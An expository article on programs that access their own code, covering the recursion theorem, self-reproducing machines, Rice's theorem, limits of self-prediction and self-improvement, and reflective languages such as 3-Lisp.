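The pairing of self-reference with if-then-else depends on the constructive form of the theorem. If-then-else is a denotational control structure, which means that what the combined program does depends only on what its parts do, not on how they are written. Self-reference is not denotational, because it uses the program's text. Case and Moelius proved that no denotational control structure complements the weaker form of the theorem, though they found some non-denotational ones that do.

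Ordinary programming languages have both abilities, so these results don't restrict practical programs. They do show that a system able to compute everything computable may still lack access to its own code. These authors call such access "self-knowledge", by which they mean only having a usable copy of the code.

### One description, used twice

Ten years after Kleene's paper, the mathematician John von Neumann arrived at the same structure while thinking about machines that build machines. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he saw reproduction as a way to get offspring that could do more complex work than their parents.

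The design has three units. A building unit, A, reads a tape that describes any machine X and builds X. A copying unit, B, reads the same tape and makes a second copy of it. A control unit runs A and B in turn and gives the new tape to the new machine. Let D stand for all three units together and d_X for the tape that describes X. Then

- A with d_X produces X
- B with d_X produces d_X
- D with d_X produces X, equipped with d_X.

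The last line holds for every machine X, including D. So D, given its own description d_D, produces another D equipped with d_D. Giving D its own description plays the same role as the step z = S(e, e) in Kleene's proof.

The tape describes D but not itself, which prevents a regress. D copies the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier would. The Python program also uses its stored text twice. It prints the text once in quotation marks, which copies the description, and once without them, which produces the code that does the printing.

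The tape can also describe extra machinery that has nothing to do with reproduction. If an accident changes that part of the tape, the offspring has different machinery and a tape that matches it, so its own offspring inherit the change. A line of machines can therefore become more capable even if none of them has a representation of what the new machinery does.

Von Neumann worked out one version in detail, on a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states. A single machine with its tape would have taken up about 200,000 cells, and nobody implemented the design, even in simplified form, until 1995. Von Neumann required his machine to be able to compute anything and also to build anything. Around 1970 Alvy Ray Smith used the recursion theorem to prove, as Freitas and Merkle report, that in grids of this kind the ability to compute anything is enough for self-reproduction.

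### Reading one's own body

A machine could also inspect itself directly instead of using a description. *Who Needs Genomes?*, by McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, identifies two reasons why von Neumann preferred a tape. First, a working machine changes while it is being copied, so the copy may not match any state the original was ever in. Second, the inner parts of a solid object are hidden, so inspecting it fully means taking it apart.

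Neither problem affects a program in a computer's memory. Its code stays the same until something overwrites it, and reading the code doesn't disturb it. The programs in Ray's Tierra reproduced this way, by copying themselves from memory. Freitas and Merkle give an even simpler case, which a ninth-grade student pointed out in 1981. On the Commodore PET, an early home computer, the two-byte program `1 LIST` prints itself, because `LIST` displays whatever program is in memory.

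Case's robot also gets hold of its own program, by reading it in a mirror. Its transparent front lets it see parts that would otherwise be hidden. It writes the copy on an outside board because, if it stored the copy inside itself in view of the mirror, each line it copied would add another line to copy.

Self-inspection needs help from outside the program, though. `1 LIST` is short because the computer's built-in software retrieves and prints the code, and the robot needs a mirror. A program that reads its own source file needs that file to exist and to match the code that is running. Python reads a program's file when the program starts. If someone then saves a new version and the running program opens the file, it reads the new code instead of its own. A quine doesn't depend on a file, because the text it needs is part of the running program.

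McMullin and colleagues suggest another reason for a separate description. In von Neumann's design, the tape also describes the building unit, which interprets tapes. A mutation in that part of the tape could change how offspring interpret their descriptions, and therefore which new machines are one mutation away. Von Neumann thought such offspring would be sterile. McMullin and colleagues agreed that they usually would be, but thought there could be exceptions.

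Researchers seeded Tierra with a program that built its offspring from an encoded description. The program decoded each instruction with a lookup table, and the description included the table. Over time, programs with altered tables appeared and reproduced reliably. As a check, the researchers put the description from one of these distant descendants into the body of the original ancestor. The ancestor could not rebuild the descendant from it, so the two programs decoded the same description differently.

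This shows that the interpretation of a self-description can evolve, but it has not yet produced any benefit. The results were preliminary, and McMullin and colleagues did not expect such a simple table to affect the course of evolution. In the Avida runs by McMullin and Hasegawa, selection eliminated the separate description. Software therefore does not need a separate self-description even to make complete copies of itself.

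### Copied or rebuilt?

If a machine and its offspring are identical, an observer may be unable to tell whether the parent copied its body or built the offspring from a description. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proves that in some cases no amount of observation can determine which happened.

Suppose every object consists of a tape and a machine, and produces two offspring. The first object has the tape 1011 and the machine 10, which matches the tape's first two digits. In one world, offspring receive a copy of the tape and a machine rebuilt from the tape's first two digits. In another, they receive copies of both the tape and the machine. Both worlds fill up with identical objects, so measuring their contents can't distinguish them. But if an experimenter changes the first object's machine to 01, its offspring have the machine 10 in the world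 where machines are rebuilt and 01 in the world where they are copied.

The same test works on the Python quine. If we add the comment `# hello` to the end of line 2 and run the program, the comment is missing from the output, because the program builds the new line 2 from the stored text. If we add the comment to the end of the stored text instead, it appears in both lines of the output. A program that reads its own source file and prints it would reproduce the comment in either position.

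Doubrovinski uses such interventions to define self-reproduction. An object qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- It multiplies without limit.
- Its offspring inherit changes to its code but not changes to its machinery.
- Its machinery can be worked out from its code.
- Its code stops multiplying if someone removes the machinery.

The last condition excludes worlds whose own rules do the copying. In one such grid, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any pattern in this grid multiplies, however simple, because of the rule rather than anything in the pattern.

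Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the definition and the proofs about it at Doubrovinski's request. That von Neumann's machine meets the definition is still a conjecture. The main missing step is a proof that its descendants can keep multiplying without running into one another.

A system may contain an accurate description of itself without using it, and its normal behaviour may look the same either way. To find out whether the system relies on the description, an investigator has to alter the description, or the thing it describes, and see what changes.

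### Programs that output an edited version of themselves

A program that has its own code can output a changed version as easily as an exact copy. In terms of the recursion theorem, f(z, x) is then an edited version of z. Here is a short example:

```
n = 1
t = 'print("n =", n + 1); print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)'
print("n =", n + 1); print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)
```

The output is the same program with `n = 2` at the top. That program outputs one with `n = 3`, and so on. If the computer saves each output over the old file and runs it, the program keeps modifying itself.

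A program can also edit its own instructions, but it has to change the stored text. If it changes only the last line, the next version will be built from the old text and the change will disappear.

A careless edit can also change more than intended. Suppose a self-describing sorting program assembles its code and replaces "16" with "108" everywhere to raise its cutoff. The instruction that makes the replacement also contains "16", so in the successor it replaces "108" with "108". The successor has a better cutoff but can no longer change it.

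In the 1960s the logician John Myhill put self-reproduction to a more ambitious use, and described machines whose offspring prove ever more theorems. Arthur Burks reprinted the paper, "The abstract theory of self-reproduction", in *Essays on Cellular Automata* (1970). The counting program above is enough to show how a series of this kind can work. Let machine n list the theorems of a theory Tₙ and also output machine n + 1. T₁ is ordinary arithmetic, and each later theory adds one axiom to the theory before it:

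Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "Tₙ is consistent"

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory of this type cannot prove its own consistency. Machine n + 1 can therefore prove everything that machine n can, plus at least one more theorem. Measured by theorems, this self-improvement never stops, and it requires only a self-description and an instruction to add one to n.

The achievement is smaller than it sounds. The guarantee that the new theorems are true comes from T₁, and no machine in the series can prove that its own theory is consistent. (Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, shows that a consistent system also can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.) If T₁ contained a false axiom, the series could become inconsistent, because a consistent theory can wrongly imply that it is inconsistent, and its successor would then contradict itself. The series also doesn't need self-modification,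 since one unchanging program could work through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and list every theorem that any machine in the series will prove.

The recursion theorem also sets a limit on automatic editors. Let h be any procedure that takes a program and always returns an edited one, such as a tool meant to correct errors. Choose f so that z obtains its own code, applies h to it, and runs the result on x. Then

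{z}(x) = {h(z)}(x)

so z and its edited version behave identically. *The Kleene Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, derives this as a corollary, and Terwijn, in *The Noneffectivity of Arslanov's Completeness Criterion and Related Theorems*, uses it as the statement of the theorem itself. It follows that no automatic editor changes the outputs of every program. In particular, none can correct every faulty program, unless some of the programs it leaves unchanged were right to begin with. An editor may still make z shorter or faster.

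The program z need not do anything useful. Suppose that h edits a program so that it adds 1 to each of its outputs. Any output of z would then have to equal itself plus 1, which is impossible, so z runs forever on every input. It obtains its own code, constructs the edited version and runs it. The edited version starts by running z, which repeats these steps. Kleene's construction avoids an infinite regress in the program's text, but running z still produces one, because z computes its output by running an edited version of itself.

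## What can a program learn about itself from its own code?

A program that has its own code can answer questions about the code's text by searching it. Questions about behaviour, such as whether the program ever outputs 0, are harder, because programs with very different code can behave identically and changing one character can alter every output. Henry Gordon Rice published the basic result on such questions in 1953.

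### Rice's theorem

A behavioural property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so two programs that behave identically either both have it or both lack it. The property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, "outputs 0 on at least one input" is a nontrivial behavioural property, but "has fewer than 100 characters" is not behavioural because it depends on the program's text.

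Rice's theorem states that for any nontrivial behavioural property, no program can always tell from a program's code whether that program has the property.

To prove it, suppose that a program D could do this. Choose a program a that has the property and a program b that lacks it. By the recursion theorem, some program z obtains its own code, runs D on it, and then does the opposite of what D's answer implies:

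```
def z(x):
    if D(my_code) == "yes":
        return b(x)
    return a(x)
```

If D outputs yes for z, then z behaves exactly like b and lacks the property. If D outputs no, then z behaves exactly like a and has the property. D is wrong about z in both cases, so no such D exists.

The same approach rules out some tools that might help a program improve itself. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, proves that no procedure can turn every program into the shortest program with the same behaviour. If such a procedure existed, we could write a program R that generates shortest programs until it finds one longer than R itself, and then runs it. R would behave like that program but be shorter, so that program would not be the shortest, which is a contradiction.

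A guarantee about a program's behavior doesn't always make its other properties computable from its code. For example, no tool can take any program that answers yes to only finitely many strings and calculate an upper limit on how many. Suppose such a tool existed. Fenner has a program apply it to its own code, get a limit n, and answer yes to exactly the strings of at most n characters. There are at least n + 1 such strings, so the limit is wrong.

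Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions with a time limit. We can find out whether a program outputs 0 on input 5 within 1,000 steps by running it for that many steps.

### Predicting one's own output

Suppose that a predictor P takes the code of a program and an input, and always returns a number as its prediction of the output. Let z obtain its own code, run P on it, and add 1:

{z}(x) = P(z, x) + 1

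If P predicts 7, z outputs 8. Since P always halts, z does too, so P fails even on a program that halts on every input.

An interpreter produces no wrong answers, but it may run forever without producing any answer. If z uses an interpreter to run itself instead of consulting P, z never halts, like the earlier program that ran an edited version of itself.

These limits also apply when one program examines another. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, derives the halting problem, Gödel's theorem and the liar paradox from a single scheme. For programs that always halt, the scheme can be pictured as a table with a row for each program and a column for each input. Changing the output that each program gives on its own code produces a new behaviour that matches no row. The programs could also be paired with inputs in some other way,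 as long as the new behaviour differs from every program on some input. Yanofsky therefore asks whether self-reference plays a role in these results.

Access to its own code lets a program act against a prediction about itself. A program that never receives the prediction could contradict it only by coincidence.

### Simulating oneself

A program can try to predict its own output with a fast simulation, but no method correctly predicts every program's output much sooner than the program produces it. For any predictor, there is a program z that runs the predictor on z's own code for up to a million steps. If the predictor answers in that time, z outputs something else. Otherwise z outputs 0. A predictor that is right about z must therefore take more than a million steps. If counting the steps doubles the work, z takes about two million, so the predictor can finish before z by at most the time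 z spends counting. The same argument works for any other time limit.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, applies the recursion theorem to a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself. Let w be the initial state of everything outside the computer and n the initial contents of its memory. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe at time t. Wolpert assumes that g is computable and that the computer can run any program. For a fixed t, the recursion theorem then provides a program n* such that, for every w,

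{n*}(w) = g(t, w, n*)

If the computer starts with n* and receives w as input, it eventually outputs the complete state of the universe at time t, including its own memory.

Wolpert proves that a computer simulating itself always finishes after the moment it simulates, so the result comes too late to be a forecast. If the computer finished simulating time t by time t, its memory at that time would contain a complete description of that same memory as well as a description of the outside world. The memory would then have to be longer than itself, which is impossible.

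One of Wolpert's examples shows that the self-referential part can take little work. Suppose t is 1,000. The computer stores the initial state of the outside world and then only counts. At step 1,000 its memory contains little more than this stored state and the number 1,000, so it can easily describe its own condition. It then calculates the outside world's state at step 1,000 and adds that to the description. Wolpert calls this a mild type of "cheating", but it satisfies the definition of self-simulation.

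Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets the assumptions. He also uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can determine, for every possible universe, whether that universe can simulate itself.

The proof of the delay assumes a complete simulation. A prediction that leaves out most details can be ready before the behavior it predicts, as when the sorting program calculated its best cutoff from two formulas without sorting anything. A program can also simulate a successor before running it. This may take longer than a real trial, but mistakes do no damage, as with the Cornell robot's simulated falls.

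### What the text adds to the behaviour

Suppose someone wants to study an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. They could receive the digits one at a time on an endless tape, or a program that prints them. The program is at least as useful, since they can run it to get the digits. In *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, Hoyrup and Rojas (2018) work out what else the program provides.

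Hoyrup and Rojas's answer uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Anyone who has a 500-bit program for a sequence knows that the sequence's complexity is at most 500 bits. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that such a bound is the only information a program adds to the sequence's digits. Anything a general procedure can work out about the sequence from a program, another procedure can work out from the digits and any upper bound on the complexity.

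Even the bound is useless when a procedure must always halt with a yes or no about a sequence. An older theorem, due to Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield and also to Ceitin, shows that in this case a program for the sequence offers no advantage over its digits. The bound can help when a procedure only has to confirm a yes and may run forever if the answer is no.

Richard Friedberg, who constructed the programming system without self-reference, also found an example of this. Call a sequence special in either of two cases:

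- It consists entirely of zeros.
- It starts with n zeros and then a 1, and some program shorter than log₂ n − 1 bits generates a sequence with the same beginning.

Someone who has only the digits can never confirm that the all-zero sequence is special, because however many zeros they have read, the next digit might be a 1 whose position takes a long program to specify.

Suppose they also know that the complexity is at most 10 bits. They read the first 4,096 digits. If these are all zeros, they can stop and answer yes, because the sequence is special even if a 1 appears later. In that case, n is at least 4,096, so log₂ n − 1 is at least 11, and a program of at most 10 bits generates the sequence. If a 1 appears among the first 4,096 digits, they search for a short enough program and answer yes if they find one.

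This extra information has little practical value here. With a bound of 1,000 bits, the same test would require reading 2¹⁰⁰² digits.

The theorem applies to the computable points of effective topological spaces. Roughly, these are objects that a program can identify through finite approximations from a suitable numbered list. For example, a program can approximate a sequence by its first digits and a function by some of its values. Hoyrup and Rojas also show that the result fails when the task is to turn one infinite object into another and the output belongs to a more complicated kind of space. In that case, a program can provide more than a description and a complexity bound.

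The theorem means that a system reading its own source has no general method for learning more about its behaviour than it could learn from its outputs and a bound on the source's length. But the theorem doesn't account for how long either approach takes. An analysis of the code might show in a second what would take years to observe. The theorem also covers only the object that the program computes. Two programs can compute the same function with very different amounts of memory, and the source can contain information about that difference that the outputs lack.

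### An interpreter for one's own language

A program needs an interpreter to work out what its code does. A Python program can contain an interpreter for Python, but that interpreter will run forever if the interpreted program does. Some languages, called total languages, avoid this problem by allowing only programs that halt. A total language would suit a self-modifying system because no modified version of the system could loop forever.

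The drawback is that a total language seems unable to interpret itself. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give the standard argument. Suppose that a program u in the language takes any code p and input x and returns the output of p. Then the language also contains a program q that computes u(x, x) + 1. On its own code, q gives

q(q) = u(q, q) + 1 = q(q) + 1

No number equals itself plus 1, so u cannot exist.

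*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a small total language with a type system, although many researchers had concluded that no total language could have one. A type is a label such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and a type checker rejects programs that combine parts incorrectly. Here, the type of a piece of code reflects the type of the program it encodes. The program q would have to treat the same code both as a program and as that program's input. The type checker rejects this, so the argument against a self-interpreter no longer applies.

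Andrej Bauer replied in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* that Brown and Palsberg's definition of a self-interpreter was too generous, because almost any total language with numbers and pairs satisfies it. For example, we could encode a program as a pair containing a number that identifies its text and the program with all possible calculations carried out. The "interpreter" then just returns the second item. Bauer acknowledged that this abuses the definition and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has a better structure. He asked for a definition that would capture the difference.

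*Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (Brown and Palsberg, 2017) distinguishes self-recognizers, which recover a program from its code, from self-evaluators, which evaluate the program and return a representation of the result. In *A study in meta*, Verkleij finds that a total language can have a self-evaluator too.

Ding and Zhang point out that practical interpreters usually receive plain text and check its types themselves. They show that F-omega can't contain an interpreter of this kind if the interpreter comes with a way to join a program's code to the code of its input. Whether a total language can interpret itself therefore depends on what its interpreter must accept and return.

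A simple compromise is to give the interpreter a budget of steps, often called fuel, and stop it when the budget runs out. *fuelled self reducer* (2025) investigates this approach for System T, the small total language that Bauer used. A self-modifying program with such an interpreter could try out any successor, but not always for long enough to see the result.

### What a particular program can know

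All these limits concern methods that must work for every program, so they don't prevent anyone from understanding a particular one. A program whose only instruction is "output 5" will output 5, and a loop that runs exactly ten times will end if each pass does. Programmers can make software easier to analyse by using only simple parts like these.

An analysis tool can also avoid errors by sometimes answering "unknown". The program z in the proof of Rice's theorem makes D wrong because D must answer yes or no. If D can answer "unknown" for z, it doesn't have to make a claim that z's behavior would contradict.

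Some programs make predictions about themselves come true. Let z be a program that runs a predictor P on its own code and outputs the prediction, so that {z}(x) = P(z, x). If P always gives an answer, its predictions about z are correct. They don't need to reflect any insight into z, because z would have output any other prediction too.

A program can also carry a proof that it has some property. A computer can check each step of the proof, even if finding it was hard. Fenner demonstrates a limit of such proofs with a program that searches for a proof that it will run forever and halts if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, the search never succeeds, so the program runs forever but the system can't prove it.

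### When can an agent stop asking its teacher?

A program can't escape these limits by rewriting itself. Lu (2026) observes in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that one fixed interpreter can run a self-modifying agent through all its changes, including changes to how it improves itself. If an agent could modify itself until it solved the halting problem, the interpreter running it would solve the problem too, which is impossible. An agent can still keep getting faster, for example by storing more answers.

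Lu also studies how an agent can establish that it has learned a rule correctly. The agent asks a teacher for the answers to particular inputs, and needs to know when it can stop. In Lu's example, the inputs are whole numbers, and the rule depends only on their last three binary digits (the 4s, 2s and 1s). The unknown rule adds some of these digits and outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. It can include or leave out each digit, so there are eight possible rules.

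Suppose that the correct rule adds the 1s and the 2s. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6:

| Input | 1s digit | 2s digit | 4s digit | Correct rule (1s + 2s) | Alternative rule (4s only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After three different questions, two rules still fit every answer. The question about 6 was wasted because we could already work out its answer from the answers for 3 and 5. If we add the binary digits of 3 and 5 column by column, and write 0 where the total is 2, we get the digits of 6, so the answer for 6 had to be 0 + 1 = 1.

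If the agent asks about 1 instead of 6, it can work out the rule. The answer 1 for input 1 means the rule includes the 1s. The answer 0 for input 3 means it must also include the 2s, and the answer 1 for input 5 means it leaves out the 4s. The agent can now answer for every whole number without the teacher. Two questions could not be enough, because two answers of 0 or 1 can distinguish at most four rules.

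Lu generalises this to rules with any number of digits or other features. The agent may rewrite its method for choosing questions, but a protected check rejects any question whose answer follows from earlier answers. If the agent's method produces no useful question, the check takes one from a list supplied in advance, which in this example contains 1, 2 and 4. The agent then always finishes with the smallest number of questions that can guarantee success.

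The guarantee depends on parts that the agent does not learn. The teacher must answer correctly, the agent must not change the check, and someone must correctly specify the possible rules and a set of questions that is enough to tell them apart. Here the specification is easy to justify, because the binary digits of 1, 2 and 4 combine to give every three-digit pattern.

Lu proves that no general procedure can produce such specifications from arbitrary code, even if there are only two candidate programs and both always halt. Suppose one candidate always outputs 0, and the other takes a number n and outputs 1 if some program e halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a procedure could read the code of both candidates and produce a finite list of test inputs such that if they agree on the list, they agree everywhere. We could then run the second candidate on each input in the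 list. If it ever outputs 1, e halts. If it always outputs 0, it agrees with the first candidate everywhere, so e never halts. The procedure would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

This also applies to a program that compares itself with a proposed successor. No general procedure can read both versions and choose a finite set of tests certain to reveal any difference in behaviour. If both versions always halt and are known to differ, the program can find a difference by trying one input after another. But no general procedure can recognise every case in which two versions behave identically.

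Approximate knowledge is often easier to get. Lu tested several stopping methods on rules with 8, 12 or 16 digits, aiming for errors on at most 2% of inputs. In one condition, 99% of the inputs came from a limited set of patterns and the rest from the full range. An agent that checked its rule against fresh answers from the teacher could stop in 91% of 600 tasks, with an average error rate of 0.3%. An agent that waited until ordinary inputs fully determined the rule could stop in only 5%, because the rare patterns seldom appeared. An agent given a list of questions identified the rule exactly every time.

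Less careful methods did worse. In another condition, where 10% of inputs came from the full range, an agent that stopped once its predictions settled exceeded the 2% error limit in 193 of 600 tasks.

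## What do reflective programming languages add to having the code?

A program's code does not show how far a run has got. The text of the sorting program is the same before it starts, halfway through a list and after it finishes. To change what it does partway through a run, a program also needs information about the run and a way to act on it. In the 1980s, computer scientists designed reflective programming languages, which provide both.

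The best known of these, 3-Lisp, builds on Lisp, a much older language in which programs and data have the same form. The Lisp expression `(+ 1 2)` adds 1 and 2, and it is also a list of three items. A quotation mark in front, as in `'(+ 1 2)`, tells Lisp to treat the expression as a list instead of evaluating it, so a program can take it apart, replace the 2 with a 5, and run the result. A Lisp program can also call the language's own interpreter, so it is easy to give the program both a description of itself and a way to run that description.

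Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, argued that these abilities are not enough for a program to reason about itself.

### Theory, connection and vantage point

Smith set three further requirements. First, the system must contain a theory of itself, because reasoning about something requires concepts for describing it as well as a way to refer to it. Second, this theory must be systematically linked to the system. Without that link, Smith wrote, the theory is as useless as a drunk's lecture on the evils of drink when he doesn't realise it applies to him. Third, the system needs a vantage point far enough away to have itself in view and close enough to see the important details.

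The main example in Smith (1982), *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, the thesis that introduced 3-Lisp, is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what they were doing when the canoe tipped over. A name for themselves or a general self-description would not help. They decide to lean downstream next time when leaving an eddy, but this conclusion is useful only if it changes how they paddle. The link between behaviour and description must therefore run both ways.

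Debuggers, the tools programmers use to pause and examine a program, already have such a link. They read the records the computer uses to run the program, so what they show is accurate, and changing those records changes what the program does next. But a debugger that runs inside the program it examines leaves its own records among the program's, and its designers must take care that the two don't interfere.

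Mathematical self-reference has no such link. A sentence in arithmetic can refer to itself, but it doesn't run, so the reference doesn't cause anything to happen. The recursion theorem does produce programs that run, but it doesn't require changes in a program's copy of its code to change the code being run. Altering the stored text of the self-printing Python program during a run changes the output but not the instructions that produce it.

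Smith gives an example of a description that fails to affect the system it is meant to govern. Suppose a program for repairing circuits reasons by logic, and its designers want it to assume the power supply works unless it can prove otherwise. If they added a sentence describing a reasoner that makes this assumption, the program could draw conclusions about such a reasoner, but its own way of reasoning would not change.

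Maes (1987) defined the two-way link in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*. A system is causally connected to its domain if a change in either the domain or the structures that represent it leads to a corresponding change in the other. For example, a program that steers a robot arm may use numbers to represent the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the numbers change, and if the program changes the numbers, the arm moves.

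Maes defines a reflective system as one that represents itself and is causally connected to that representation. By definition, the representation is always accurate for the aspects it covers, and the system always behaves as the representation specifies. A source file often doesn't meet this requirement, because editing it may not affect a run already in progress.

Causal connection has ordinary uses. Suppose a program consists of hundreds of if-then rules, and a programmer wants a record of which rules it applies. In most languages, the programmer would have to change every rule or alter the interpreter. Maes points out that in a reflective language, the programmer can add one rule that prints any rule whenever it has the highest priority. The programmer can later remove this rule without changing the others.

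### How 3-Lisp represents a run

3-Lisp uses two main concepts to describe a running program, the environment and the continuation. The environment records the current values of variables. The continuation is what remains to be done with the result of the current expression. Suppose a program is calculating `(+ 2 (* 3 x))`, which means 2 + 3x, and is about to look up x. If x is 5, the environment contains x = 5, and the continuation is "multiply by 3, add 2, and pass on the result". The code contains neither the value 5 nor the fact that the program has reached x.

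A metacircular interpreter, which is an interpreter for a language written in that same language, can keep track of both. In outline, it works like this:

```
process(expression, env, cont):
    a number:         give it to cont
    a variable:       look it up in env, give the value to cont
    an ordinary call: process the arguments,
                      then process the procedure's body with cont
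    a reflective call: run the procedure right here,
                      on the raw arguments, env and cont
```

The core of the real version takes 34 lines. Lisp programmers had written metacircular interpreters for decades, but without the last case. Those interpreters accurately model how the language works, but Smith shows that they are not causally connected to the run in progress. If a program starts one and uses it to run a second program, the second program's variables are separate from the first's. If the second program executes an instruction to quit, it ends, but the interpreter running it continues.

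3-Lisp makes the link by treating the metacircular interpreter as the program that actually runs the user's code. The interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program at level 0. Since that interpreter is also a 3-Lisp program, another copy at level 2 runs it, and so on without end. Smith calls this a reflective tower. The interpreters all have the same code, but each has its own environment and continuation.

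The last case in the outline lets a program use the tower. When level 1 reaches a call to a reflective procedure, it runs the procedure as part of itself instead of interpreting it as part of the user's program. It passes the procedure the text of the arguments, the environment and the continuation. The procedure can read and change these, and decide how the level below continues. It also has a vantage point on level 0, because its own variables and unfinished work belong to level 1 and can't get mixed up with those of level 0.

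### A program that changes what happens next

Smith's example of a program that captures its own continuation uses a reflective procedure called `scheme-catch`, shortened here to `catch`. The program is meant to calculate 2 + 3 × 4/(x − 1), but if x is 1 this would mean dividing by zero, so it needs a way out:

```
(+ 2 (catch punt
       (* 3 (/ 4 (if (= x 1)
                     (punt 15)
                     (- x 1))))))
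```

The procedure `catch` works roughly as follows:

```
catch(name, body), given env and cont K:
    in env, let name stand for this reflective procedure:
        (answer), given env2 and cont J:
            process answer in env2 and give the result to K
    process body in env and give the result to K
```

If x is 3, the program never uses `punt`, and the answer is 2 + 3 × 4/2 = 8. If x is 1, the run goes like this:

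1. The interpreter reaches `catch`. The continuation at this point, K, is "add 2 and pass on the result".
2. Because `catch` is reflective, it runs at level 1 and receives K. It defines `punt` and lets level 0 go on with the multiplication.
3. Level 0 reaches `(punt 15)`. The continuation is now J, "divide 4 by the result, multiply by 3, add 2, and pass on the result".
4. `punt` also runs at level 1. It receives J but ignores it, and gives 15 to K.
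5. K adds 2, and the program returns 17.

If `punt` had passed 15 to J instead, the answer would have been 2.8. The program abandons a division and a multiplication that it had already started to set up, without any change to its source. Many languages have a built-in command for this kind of exit. In 3-Lisp, users can define such commands themselves, because the continuation is an object that a program can hold and use. They can even define basic constructs such as `if` this way.

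A reflective procedure can also ignore the continuation. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières and Smith, 1984) gives the example of a reflective procedure `quit` that only returns the word "done". When a user types `(quit)` at the level 1 prompt, the level 2 prompt appears, because `quit` has ended the level 1 interpreter. The user then types `(+ 2 (quit))` and arrives at level 3. The addition never happens, because the interpreter that would have carried it out no longer exists.

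### An infinite tower in a finite computer

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but none needs to because, as Des Rivières and Smith observe, almost every level just runs the standard interpreter code on another copy of that code. They call such levels boring. A program's degree of introspection is the lowest level number above which all levels are boring. It is 1 for an ordinary program and 2 for a program whose own reflective procedures run at level 1.

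A conventional interpreter written in another language can start by running the user's 3-Lisp program directly. If it reaches a reflective procedure it can't handle, it starts again with one copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter between itself and the program, and adds another copy each time it gets stuck. Any program with a finite degree of introspection needs only a finite number of copies.

Des Rivières and Smith thought it unlikely that anyone could determine a program's degree of introspection without running it, and no method can do so for every program. A program could run some ordinary program e and call a reflective procedure only if e halts. Its degree would be 2 if e halts and 1 if it doesn't, so a method that always found the degree would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

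Adding copies also slows the program. If each one made it ten times slower, three would make it a thousand times slower. A better method moves up a level only when a reflective procedure needs it, and moves back down once that level is doing only routine work again. To move up, the system must be able to produce the state that the higher level would have had if it had been running all along.

Des Rivières (1984), in an earlier summary with the same title, explains why this is possible. Each main procedure of the 3-Lisp interpreter finishes by passing all remaining work to the next one. No unfinished work builds up one level above, so the continuation there is the same each time one of these procedures starts, and the system can create it the first time a program needs it. According to des Rivières and Smith, the system can represent everything above the current level by the highest level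 number reached so far and a finite list of continuations.

### Reflection with and without the tower

Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand showed in 1984 that a program can get much the same access without a tower. They reviewed this work in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988). They describe an interpreter with three registers, or storage slots, which hold the current expression, environment and continuation. Reification turns the contents of the registers into data that the program can use. The reverse operation, reflection (a term they use more narrowly than Smith does), loads data from the program into the registers.

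The drawback of having only one set of registers is that loading a new continuation discards the old one, along with any work that was waiting for a result. It is also unclear what should happen if a procedure reifies the registers and then finishes without loading anything back.

Wand and Friedman therefore added a fourth item, the metacontinuation, which holds the state of the interpreter above and, through it, the rest of the tower. It behaves like a list of continuations. The system adds the current continuation to the list to start a new interpreter below, and takes one off to return to the level above. The two operations undo each other, so nothing gets lost. Wand and Friedman explained the tower in conventional terms, whereas Smith had used a language that was itself reflective.

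In one of their examples, k is the continuation "print this value and show the level 0 prompt again", and code at level 1 builds a pair from the results of `(k 2)` and `(k 3)`. Without a tower, the first call prints 2 and discards the unfinished pair. With a tower, the unfinished pair is kept at level 1 while the user works at the new prompt. If the user ends that session with the value `foo`, `foo` becomes the first half of the pair, and the second call prints 3. If the user ends the next session with `bar`, the pair is complete, and `(foo . bar)` appears on the screen.

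A system can represent and alter its own execution without a tower, but the tower keeps track of the work that led up to the alteration. *Reification without Evaluation* presents an interpreter in which the tower is a simple addition, entirely separate from the part that evaluates expressions. The interpreter doesn't require Smith's changes to how Lisp handles quotation and evaluation.

### Running the description or obeying it

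In 3-Lisp, the self-representation is the interpreter program together with the data it works on. Maes calls this procedural reflection. The representation can't become inaccurate, because the system runs from it and has no other. If a reflective procedure changes the sorting program's cutoff from 16 to 108 in the environment, the next comparison uses 108.

In procedural reflection, one representation must be both a good basis for reasoning about the system and efficient to run. These aims often conflict, since the details that make code fast tend to make it hard to reason about. Procedural reflection also carries out harmful changes as reliably as useful ones, so the program still needs an evaluation signal or a model of its running time to choose a good cutoff.

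Maes contrasts this with declarative reflection, in which the self-representation is a set of statements about the system that the interpreter has to make true. A statement might limit time or memory and need not specify how to stay within the limit. This is closer to how people describe what they want from a program, but the interpreter has to work out how to do it.

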